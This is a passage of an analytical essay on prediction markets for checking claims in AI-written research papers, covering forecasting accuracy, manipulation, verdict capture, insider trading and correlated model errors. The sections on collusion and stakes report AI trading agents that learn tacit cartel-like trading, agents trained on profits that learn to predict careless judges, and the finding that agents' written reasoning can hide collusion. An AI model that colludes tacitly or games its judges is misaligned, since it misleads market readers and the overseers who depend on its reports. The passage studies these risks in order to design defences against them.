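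The bigger problem is that no outsider replicated the claims to establish which were true. Some claims had a final status in the system's files, such as "verified" or "killed". Takagi counted each of the others as true if the system that wrote it was at least 70% confident in it and false if its confidence was below 50%, and he dropped the claims in between. A good score therefore partly reflects agreement between language models, a circularity Takagi acknowledges. He also reports that the forecasters read the full files, which listed each claim's status and the confidence of the system that wrote it, so they could see the answers unless he removed those entries first.

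Takagi's most striking result depends on this circular standard. The five forecasters gave one claim, a statistical audit of an earlier finding, an average 28% chance of holding up. Takagi counts it as a surprising discovery because it was "actually verified", but the verification he cites is the author's own 78% confidence in the claim.

The benchmark of 0.25 is also too easy to beat, since most of the claims counted as true. Takagi doesn't say how many of the 17 did, and his calibration table covers 18 claims, of which 13 were true. If 12 of the 17 were true, giving every claim that base rate as its probability would score about 0.208. If 13 were, it would score 0.180, practically the same as the 0.177 of his five forecasters. An operator wouldn't know the exact base rate in advance but could estimate it from a few past audits. With so few claims, even the gap between 0.177 and 0.208 could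 easily be luck.

His design is worth repeating with several models, a few hundred claims and independent replications. The replications would make up almost all of the cost.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

AI systems have done far better on elections, company results and other world events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best programs on Metaculus trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question. Wilson found that by the summer of 2026 the gap was only 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935). The four highest-ranked individual forecasters were still people.

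ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of these, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

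Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, so the programs are being compared with people who made their forecasts two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because its people and programs forecast in the same season. Programs therefore seem to match people on questions of this kind, or come very close.

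### Why that skill may not carry over to research claims

Part of the skill is using other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their deadline. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) calculates the score for submitting that price unchanged. It is 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

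The best systems do better than the copier. Cassi's scored about 5.7 points more, and the superforecasters scored about 4.7 more. But an unchecked claim in an AI-written paper has no starting price unless the operator sets one from p-values or a base rate. If all the traders are programs that rely on the current price, a poor opening price could persist through a lot of trading.

World events are also easier to predict than replications. Half of the market questions on ForecastBench were already nearly certain, with prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Market prices on these questions had an average Brier score of about 0.08, compared with 0.22 in Chandrashekar and colleagues' replication market. Much of the remaining skill is in finding the latest news and statistics quickly. Programs do this very well, but it helps little with a claim that nobody has tested.

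A contract that pays only if an audit takes place is a conditional forecast of whether an experiment will succeed if a laboratory repeats it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed superforecasters. Whether a claim would replicate is probably a simpler conditional question, because drawing the claim at random for an audit has no effect on whether it is true.

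AI research may be particularly hard to forecast, for both people and programs. Alexander writes that the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one that autumn. A trader who is sure that a reported gain is too large to be real could be making the same mistake, although forecasters who underestimate the whole field's progress don't necessarily misjudge single papers.

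### Predicting experiments directly

The most relevant evidence comes from asking AI systems to predict the results of experiments they haven't seen. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave 13 set-ups of leading models 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, differing only in one additive, by how much product they yielded. The models could search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours, but the rules forbade looking up the results.

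On the 100 tasks drawn from published papers, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.23 for the worst set-up to 0.48 for the best. Tu and colleagues left out experiments with obvious trends and chose most of the tasks partly by how difficult they were for a leading model, so these averages probably understate how well the models would do on typical experiments. The other 16 tasks used unpublished experiments and were not selected this way. On those, 12 of the 13 set-ups ranked the results significantly better than chance. The models therefore have some ability to predict results, although their rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements.

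Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took almost five times as long as at medium effort but didn't improve its forecasts. The models' errors often came from carefully simulating something that was easy to calculate but had little influence on the result. If extra effort typically doesn't help, an operator can't get more accurate prices from AI traders just by offering a subsidy large enough to pay for longer study.

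Models may do better on machine learning, the subject of many AI-written papers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Five models then read the code for each change and predicted the new score without running anything. In 82% of cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

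Here, extra reasoning did improve the predictions of the three strongest models. The models also showed no sign of being more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models', which is reassuring because a model trading in this kind of market may have to price its own developer's papers.

However, the 82% may overstate how well the models would predict real claims. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, and some of those may have been easy to spot. Real papers hardly ever propose such changes. The models' accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, so a trader with an excellent record on one kind of experiment could be mediocre on another. Every model also underestimated large effects, so it would undervalue contracts that pay out if an unusually big improvement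 is real.

These two studies tested the ability to predict what an experiment would show. A trader who prices a finished paper needs the slightly different skill of judging whether a reported result was luck, error or exaggeration. A model that predicts experiments well has an advantage there, because it can detect when a reported result is far from its own prediction.

A larger test, in social science, is due to open in December 2026. The Agency Fund's *Can computational models predict the outcomes of social science experiments?* announces a competition, with $500,000 in prizes, to forecast the results of randomised trials from their published plans. The trials will still be unfinished, so no model can have seen the results in its training data. The announcement cites recent work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments no worse than people did. The first round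 of results is due in May 2027.

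## Manipulating the price or the verdict

Forecasting tests reward only accuracy, but some traders in a market on research claims, whether people or programs, will have other interests. A company may spend money to raise the price on its own system's paper. A trader with a large bet may try to influence whoever decides whether the claim held up. Someone who runs the replication can bet first and then make sure it produces the result she bet on. These attacks need different defences, and a defence against one can make another more profitable.

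### How a manipulator can make a price more accurate

Suppose a company pushes the price of its claim from 50% to 80% in the earlier LMSR example with b = 100, although a careful reader would give the claim only a 22% chance of holding. The push raises the reader's expected profit from betting against the claim from about $17 to about $78. The company expects to lose that $61 difference, so it has in effect raised the reward for proving it wrong.

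*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a formal model of a manipulator who cares about profit but also wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. If the other traders know which way manipulators lean on average, they allow for it, and the average lean doesn't affect the price. They can't predict how far a particular manipulator will go, so some errors remain, and informed traders make money by correcting them. That attracts more informed traders, which can make prices more accurate on average than they would be without a manipulator.

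Buying a contract pushes its price up if everyone else behaves as before. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* answers the objection that buying must always have this effect. His claim is about cases where the other traders expect manipulation and have time to respond.

### Laboratory and field tests

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. Their traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation had little effect. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and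 colleagues paid manipulators to mislead people who were watching the prices. The manipulators tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments, however, manipulators paid for their own trading losses, and each could leave the costly trades needed to move the price to the others. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed both restraints. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing, and each clue had a two-in-three chance of being correct. In most rounds they faced a single manipulator who knew the answer and held a third of the cash in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money a group of observers put on the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't reduce it.

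In two sessions without manipulators, average prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best possible estimate from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each kind, so the exact figures mean little. But a company with a product to sell may also care far more about its audience than about its trading losses. The traders' unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained some information, which would help on an ordinary exchange, but an LMSR market has no such offers.

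The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), an experiment on 817 live markets on Manifold, where people traded a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, the researchers randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or do nothing. No bet cost more than the equivalent of $2. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

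Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered from 33% of the disturbance within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered from 47%, compared with 23% for those whose question did not. The statistical evidence for both differences is weak, but they fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which a false price lasts longer when traders treat the price itself as evidence, and never recovers if they rely on it completely. This is worrying for claims in AI-written papers, because traders will seldom have a second set of odds to compare.

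A follow-up on 110 markets that used money traders could withdraw gave similar results. The researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices partly recovered, but prices in the raised group stayed above those in the lowered group on all six days with full data.

These experiments are consistent with Hanson and Oprea's theory, because the other traders had no reason to expect a manipulator. The experiments also show that small, unexpected manipulations can affect prices for months. A sudden jump to 80% would look more suspicious and might fade faster, though Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts.

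### What a false price costs

The company loses at most $91.6 by pushing the price from 50% to 80%, and only if the claim fails its check, but it may gain far more. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, prices help determine which ideas get scarce laboratory time. They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion. If a high price persuaded investors to put up a thousandth of that sum, the company would raise $2.6 million, more than 28,000 times its maximum loss.

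Enough people betting against the company could correct the false price, but a careful reader expects to make only $78, less than the $150 that three hours of her time are worth at $50 an hour. She has no reason to read the paper, so the false price may stand. If the operator audits only 2% of claims and refunds bets on the rest, her expected profit falls to $1.56 and the company's expected loss to $1.22. Manipulation then costs the company almost nothing, unless the operator multiplies the payments on audited claims.

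Hanson and Oprea's argument fails when informed traders lack the money or motive to correct a manipulated price, or when readers act on that price before anyone corrects it. A rich manipulator, such as a company that gains millions from a high price, can also push the price back up after every correction and keep losing money to the traders who correct it.

A larger subsidy gives readers more reason to correct the price. With b at 1,000, a reader who spots the company's push expects to make $778, which easily pays for her time. But the operator's maximum loss rises to $693 per claim. Whatever the value of b, this push costs the manipulator at most about 1.3 times the operator's maximum loss. To make it cost up to $300,000, the operator would have to risk losing about $227,000 on one claim. The operator can therefore use a subsidy to pay people to correct prices, but can't realistically make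 manipulation too expensive for a company with a lot to gain.

Position limits, which cap how much each person can bet, restrain honest traders as well as manipulators. If nobody can spend more than $20, a trader with excellent reasons for believing the probability is 80% can move the price only from 50% to 59%. Five accounts acting together could still push it to 80%, so the operator would have to check identities, which costs money and may deter critics who want to stay anonymous.

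Making companies disclose their trades is easier and lets others allow for the companies' bias, but readers may then trust the market too little. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied less on the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led them to make worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

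### Capturing the verdict

A trader who can control the ruling doesn't need to persuade other traders. Polymarket's record shows how this might happen. On its international platform, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If others dispute the proposal twice, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the question, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

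Disputes are uncommon, but they can involve very large markets. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as a "permanent" peace deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

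Penalizing voters on the losing side creates the same problem as paying readers to agree with one another. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed the wrong answer. Its example is a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this market had about $7 million in trading volume and paid out on "Yes", although no qualifying agreement existed.

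When the survey appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Some voters also have bets on the questions they decide. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes an analysis of 50 randomly chosen disputes that went to a vote. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the outcome, and these voters always voted in line with their bets. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five. The two analyses may have counted different kinds of dispute or stake.

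Neither figure proves that anyone voted dishonestly, since someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "No" has good reason to bet and vote that way. UMA's founder told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any result. But nobody could use these records to tell a sincere voter from a bribed one, which is reason enough to keep judges from betting.

Buying control would be expensive but perhaps not prohibitive. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA's designers meant a controlling share of the tokens to cost more than anyone could earn from a false ruling. In May 2026, all the tokens together were worth about $46 million, so 65% of them would have cost $30 million. Trading volume on the Iran market was more than ten times that amount. However, volume counts every resale, so it overstates what anyone could win,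 and buying that many tokens would drive up their price. Lobbying existing holders is much cheaper, and DL News saw chat logs in which one holder said that prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets.

The operator can also influence the verdict. In a $12 million market on Polymarket, traders bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, and the odds of "Yes" reached 96.5%, apparently because someone with about a tenth of the votes had announced support for it. Polymarket then stated that credible reports did not agree that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on "No". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who complained, after an $85 million dispute over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, that Polymarket had changed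 the rules and voters were "forced to ratify" them.

Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of market rules. Many were probably helpful, but whoever writes a clarification while people are trading can decide who wins. For research claims, the operator could leave such decisions to an outside referee, though rulings would be slower and more expensive.

### Making a false verdict unprofitable

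Liu, Yang and colleagues propose that voters who could swing a ruling should have at least as much money at stake as anyone could gain from a false one. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond to appeal it to a more trusted second panel. If the panel agreed with the appeal, it would confiscate the stakes of those who had voted for the false answer and use the money to compensate traders.

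Voters would also receive a reward for checking the evidence, because otherwise too few might take part. In a simulation based on Polymarket's past disputes, 99% of the markets the system could accept needed a reward of no more than about $120, or $500 if checking was expensive. These figures don't include the second panel, and the whole defence depends on that panel being honest.

The system would use the amount people have bet to estimate how much a cheat could gain. For research claims, this estimate could be far too low. If a favourable ruling wins a company $300,000 of laboratory time, the required stake should be at least $300,000, even if traders have bet only a few hundred dollars. The operator can't see most of these benefits outside the market, and few scientists would put up that much money to judge a paper.

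A simpler defence is to appoint judges, pay them a fixed fee and forbid them to trade. They should also declare any shares in the company, and any work for it or its rivals. In a field where only a few dozen people can assess a claim, these rules may exclude most of the qualified judges or keep the best-informed people out of the market. Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own markets instead of using outside voters, but traders must then trust Kalshi.

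### Rigging the check

An honest judge can still reach a false verdict if someone tampers with the evidence. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settle on the coin's market price at the end of each interval. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes an analysis of about 16,000 of these contracts. The researchers found repeated bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the final seconds. They estimated that this trading moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months.

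The manipulator has to pay to move the bitcoin price, so the trick works only when a small push can change the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models this and finds that manipulation is most profitable when a push can still decide the contract. In research, the similar opportunity is near a contract's threshold. If a contract requires a gain of 3 points and the laboratory measures 2.9, another run or a slightly different analysis could turn a "No" into a "Yes". Settling contracts by bands of results, or paying in proportion to the measured gain, would make such small changes less profitable but the contracts harder to understand.

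Making a sound claim fail is often easier than making a false one pass. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. If the person running it secretly uses a quarter of the planned sample, the chance falls to about 37%. Any "No" contracts she bought beforehand for around 10 cents would then be worth about 63 cents. A trader who expects to lose can also get her money back by delaying the test, if the rules return all stakes when it isn't finished on time.

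Larger subsidies help to correct false prices, but they also make this kind of cheating more attractive. For example, after traders have moved the price of a sound claim from 50% to 80%, someone could bet against it and then make the replication fail.

| b | Most it costs to push the price from 50% to 80% | Operator's greatest possible loss | Most the cheat can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $92 | $69 | $161 |
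| 1,000 | $916 | $693 | $1,609 |
| 327,000 | $300,000 | $227,000 | $526,000 |

Multiplying payments on audited claims has the same effect. With b at 100 and payments multiplied by 50, the cheat could make about $8,000 on one claim, roughly eight times the cost of a replication in Holzmeister and colleagues' trial, excluding researchers' pay. Position limits work better here than they do against price manipulation. If nobody could spend more than $20 on a claim, the most she could make without the multiplier would fall from $161 to about $55, though honest traders would face the same limit.

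The operator should also fix the sample size and analysis before trading opens, forbid auditors from betting, and choose which claims to audit after trading closes, so that auditors can't bet on a claim knowing they will test it. Someone who expects to run all the audits could still bet in advance, so it helps to assign laboratories at random too. Having a second laboratory repeat every test would catch many cheats but double the bill for replications. Repeating a random tenth of the tests would add only 10% and might deter most people from cheating if the penalty were heavy enough.

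### Trading on inside information

Someone who learns the result early can profit without changing it. In October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ahart writes in her report on science markets that the Norwegian officials who oversee the prize investigated. A laboratory that has finished a replication but not yet published it is in much the same position as the prize committee.

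*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that in April 2026 US prosecutors brought the first federal charges for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused a soldier of using classified information about a military operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket.

The problem appears to be wider. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at bets on outcomes that the market gave a chance of 35% or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, but 52% won in markets on military and defence matters. At fair prices, no more than about 35% should have won. Unusually skilful traders might explain some of the excess, but successful bets also became more common just before these markets closed, which points to leaks.

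Many economists would see a benefit in insider trading on a prediction market, because the market exists to draw out what people privately know. An insider who buys at 10 cents and drives the price to 90 makes it more accurate for everyone who sees it afterwards. *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that easy, pseudonymous access makes these markets good at gathering information and also convenient for insiders.

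The value of an insider's bet to outsiders depends on what the insider knows. A leak a few hours before an announcement gives readers information they would soon have had anyway. But if a company's engineer knows that a paper's result came from repeated reruns that the paper left out, her bet might be the only warning outsiders ever get. Her bet helps them most if she trades early, and less if she keeps quiet and waits for a better price.

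The cost of insider trading also depends on the type of market. On an ordinary exchange, insiders win money from other traders, who may eventually leave. Under an LMSR, the operator pays the insiders. If someone who already knows the verdict moves the price from 50% to nearly 100%, she collects almost the whole $69 subsidy, leaving almost nothing to reward others for reading the paper.

Closing the market before any audit begins prevents people from betting with knowledge of the audit's result. But the price then can't respond to new evidence, and in Holzmeister and colleagues' trial it would have stayed fixed for almost two years. The operator could open a new market for late evidence, though that would require a second subsidy.

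Disclosure is probably better than banning people who know how a paper came about from trading. A system's developer could publish its complete logs before trading opens, which would give every trader the same evidence. But companies may refuse to reveal valuable methods, and someone still has to read the logs. Policing a ban is expensive and may catch only careless people. Polymarket hired a former FBI official to look for political insiders, and by late October 2026 it had investigated dozens of bets on the US midterm elections, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). It had reportedly referred at least two of those cases to its regulator.

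## What AI traders do to the independence of a market

A market can fail even when nobody cheats and every trader forecasts well. Combining many forecasts works because different traders make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, and the combined forecast of a thousand models might be little more accurate than the forecast of one.

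### How many independent opinions?

Buzbas and Devezer's formula for replications applies to traders too. Suppose n traders make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their forecasts is then only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the variance of the n errors and the covariance of every pair. As n grows, the variances average away but the covariances don't.

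If the correlation between traders' errors is r = 0.5, 100 traders carry about as much information as two independent traders, and adding more traders can't raise that above 1/r, or two. If each trader is typically 20 points away from the best possible forecast, the average of 100 independent traders would be about 2 points away, but the average of 100 traders with this correlation would be about 14 points away.

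A market price can be worse than a simple average of the traders' estimates. Suppose ten copies of a model read a paper, and each notices the same reassuring detail, which justifies raising the price from 50% to 60%, or multiplying the odds by 1.5. If each copy treats the earlier trades as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, the price ends at 98%. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a well-designed market can produce good prices from naive traders, but only if their errors are independent.

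### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well, but the more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

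Several papers have measured the effective number directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. The setup closest to a prediction market is in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), where ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded through an LMSR on questions about common misconceptions.

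| Source | Participants | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine AI judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People aren't fully independent either, and Kohli estimates that ten human judges count as four to six independent ones.

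Begin and colleagues' ten traders got 68% of questions right, no better than the 70% for one copy working alone. Forty traders did no better than ten. The questions may exaggerate the problem because they involve common misconceptions, which models pick up from the same text.

Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for people. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. On questions where yes and no are equally likely, two perfectly calibrated forecasters who use unrelated clues and always say 30% or 70% would have errors with a correlation of 0.84 by this measure. A figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't establish that the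 models share mistakes.

Nor is a low correlation worth having at any price. Begin and colleagues found that preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer, raised the correlation between copies of a larger model from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the trade-off. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

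p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 4.2% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while keeping r at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 7% lowers it to 2.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar in 15 open models, whose judgements they read from the models' internal activity. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, that share rose slightly.

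The best model to add is one that is both accurate and different from the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best mix of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The least replaceable off-the-shelf model was Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The paper reports no margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

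### Betting on a sibling's paper

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when a model prices a paper written by the same model or a closely related one. Kim and colleagues had some models mark the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It underrated more accurate models. So AI traders may overprice flawed papers by related models and underprice sound papers by better ones.

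Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this, because a judge can share an answer's mistake without knowing who wrote it. The bias may vary with the task. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of it when models predicted the results of machine-learning experiments.

The operator could ban a model family from trading on its own papers, and the market would lose little if other families were available. The ban would matter most if the developer used the price as a reward in training. Without the ban, the system would then learn to write papers with whatever flaws other models in its family miss.

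### One operator with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Software makes this easy, because one person can run a thousand agents with different names and writing styles.

Under a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), moving the price costs the same whether a trader uses one account or many. But extra accounts let a trader get around limits on how much each trader may bet, and they can make one opinion look like a consensus. They also give a trader far more influence in a survey that weights every participant equally than in an LMSR market.

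A trader with many accounts can also fake a good reputation. If 1,000 accounts each guess at random on ten even bets, about one will get all ten right. The trader can then close the others and present that one as an expert's, which undermines systems that give more weight to traders with good records.

A hundred honest people using the same model create much the same problem. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) mentions that since May 2026 customers of the American broker Robinhood have been able to connect their own AI agents to their accounts. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament for programs in which the platform offers every builder the same template to customise. The programs also post their forecasts and reasons where all participants can read them.

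### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs can learn to avoid competing with each other without being told to and without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two programs learn an asset's true value each period and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price without knowing who placed which order. The two informed programs would earn the most if both kept their orders small, because large orders push the price towards the true value and use up the profit. But each can gain by trading a little more than the other, and this competition normally makes the price accurate.

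The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each possible order. It usually picks the best one and occasionally tries another at random. The programs ended up earning more than competing traders would, and prices became less informative. Dou and colleagues identified two causes:

- When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the programs learned to punish. If the price moved too far, both traded aggressively for a while, which wiped out the gain from breaking ranks.
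- When there was a lot of random trading, the programs made no threats. Large orders had the most variable profits, so a program often stopped placing them after some bad luck and never found out that it had only been unlucky. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one program to trade harder for one period, and watched how its rival responded. In their version of the trading market, Q-learning programs had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a perfect cartel. The rival never reacted, and the program that traded harder made money. The learning bias had caused the cartel-like trading. Small language models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed habits and ignored the rival, while GPT-5.5, with no special training, traded almost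 exactly as a competitive trader should.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. That may matter in court, but a price that leaves out what the traders know misleads readers whether or not the law calls the traders' behavior collusion.

A market on research claims differs from these simulations in ways that make collusion harder. Most contracts are one-off, so traders have fewer chances to punish someone who stops colluding. Under an LMSR, a trader who holds back also leaves profit for the next trader. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50%, a trader who believes the probability is 80% but stops buying at 65% gives up about $5.40 of her expected $19 profit, and any outsider who agrees with her can collect it. Dou and colleagues' theory also predicts less collusion as the number of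 informed traders grows. They gave all their programs the same algorithm and settings, which helped the programs collude but wasn't essential.

The learning bias is the bigger worry, because random audits with multiplied payments create the noisy rewards that cause it. At a 2% audit rate, an agent that learns from its own profits may earn nothing on dozens of good bets and then lose thousands of dollars in one unlucky audit. It could easily learn to make only timid bets. Training on simulated markets that settle every contract would reduce this risk.

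*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that most of the evidence comes from simulations. It also warns against relying on agents' written reasoning to detect collusion. In one study it describes, the model with the most faithful explanations still set prices above the competitive level. No one can detect collusion across a market from a single firm's records, but an operator who runs the LMSR sees every trade.

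### What a stake means to an agent

A bet makes a person careful because she doesn't want to lose her money. An AI agent trades with someone else's money, and its training determines how it responds to an instruction to maximise profit. Galanis gave three AI traders private clues that together settled a question, and let them trade for several rounds. He told some to consider only the current round and others to plan for future profits. The instruction didn't significantly affect the accuracy of prices. Economic theory predicts this result, but the agents' messages suggest that they weren't planning. They tended to reveal more of their clues in rounds three, six and nine, as if the market were about to close, even when several rounds remained.

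Stakes can still work even if the agent doesn't care about them. An owner may replace an agent that loses money, and a developer may train agents on their trading profits. An agent trained that way will learn whatever makes money, including how to predict a careless judge. An agent that bets badly also runs out of money and loses influence over prices.

But money can move to better traders only if some traders are better than others. Begin and colleagues let ten copies of a model keep their winnings over 50 questions, yet the market did no better than a single copy, probably because copies tend to win and lose together.

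### When people leave or copy the AI price

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and rival programs were competing for the rest. The article predicts that, if AI forecasters keep improving, skilled people will no longer profit consistently, and programs will compete to win money from sports fans.

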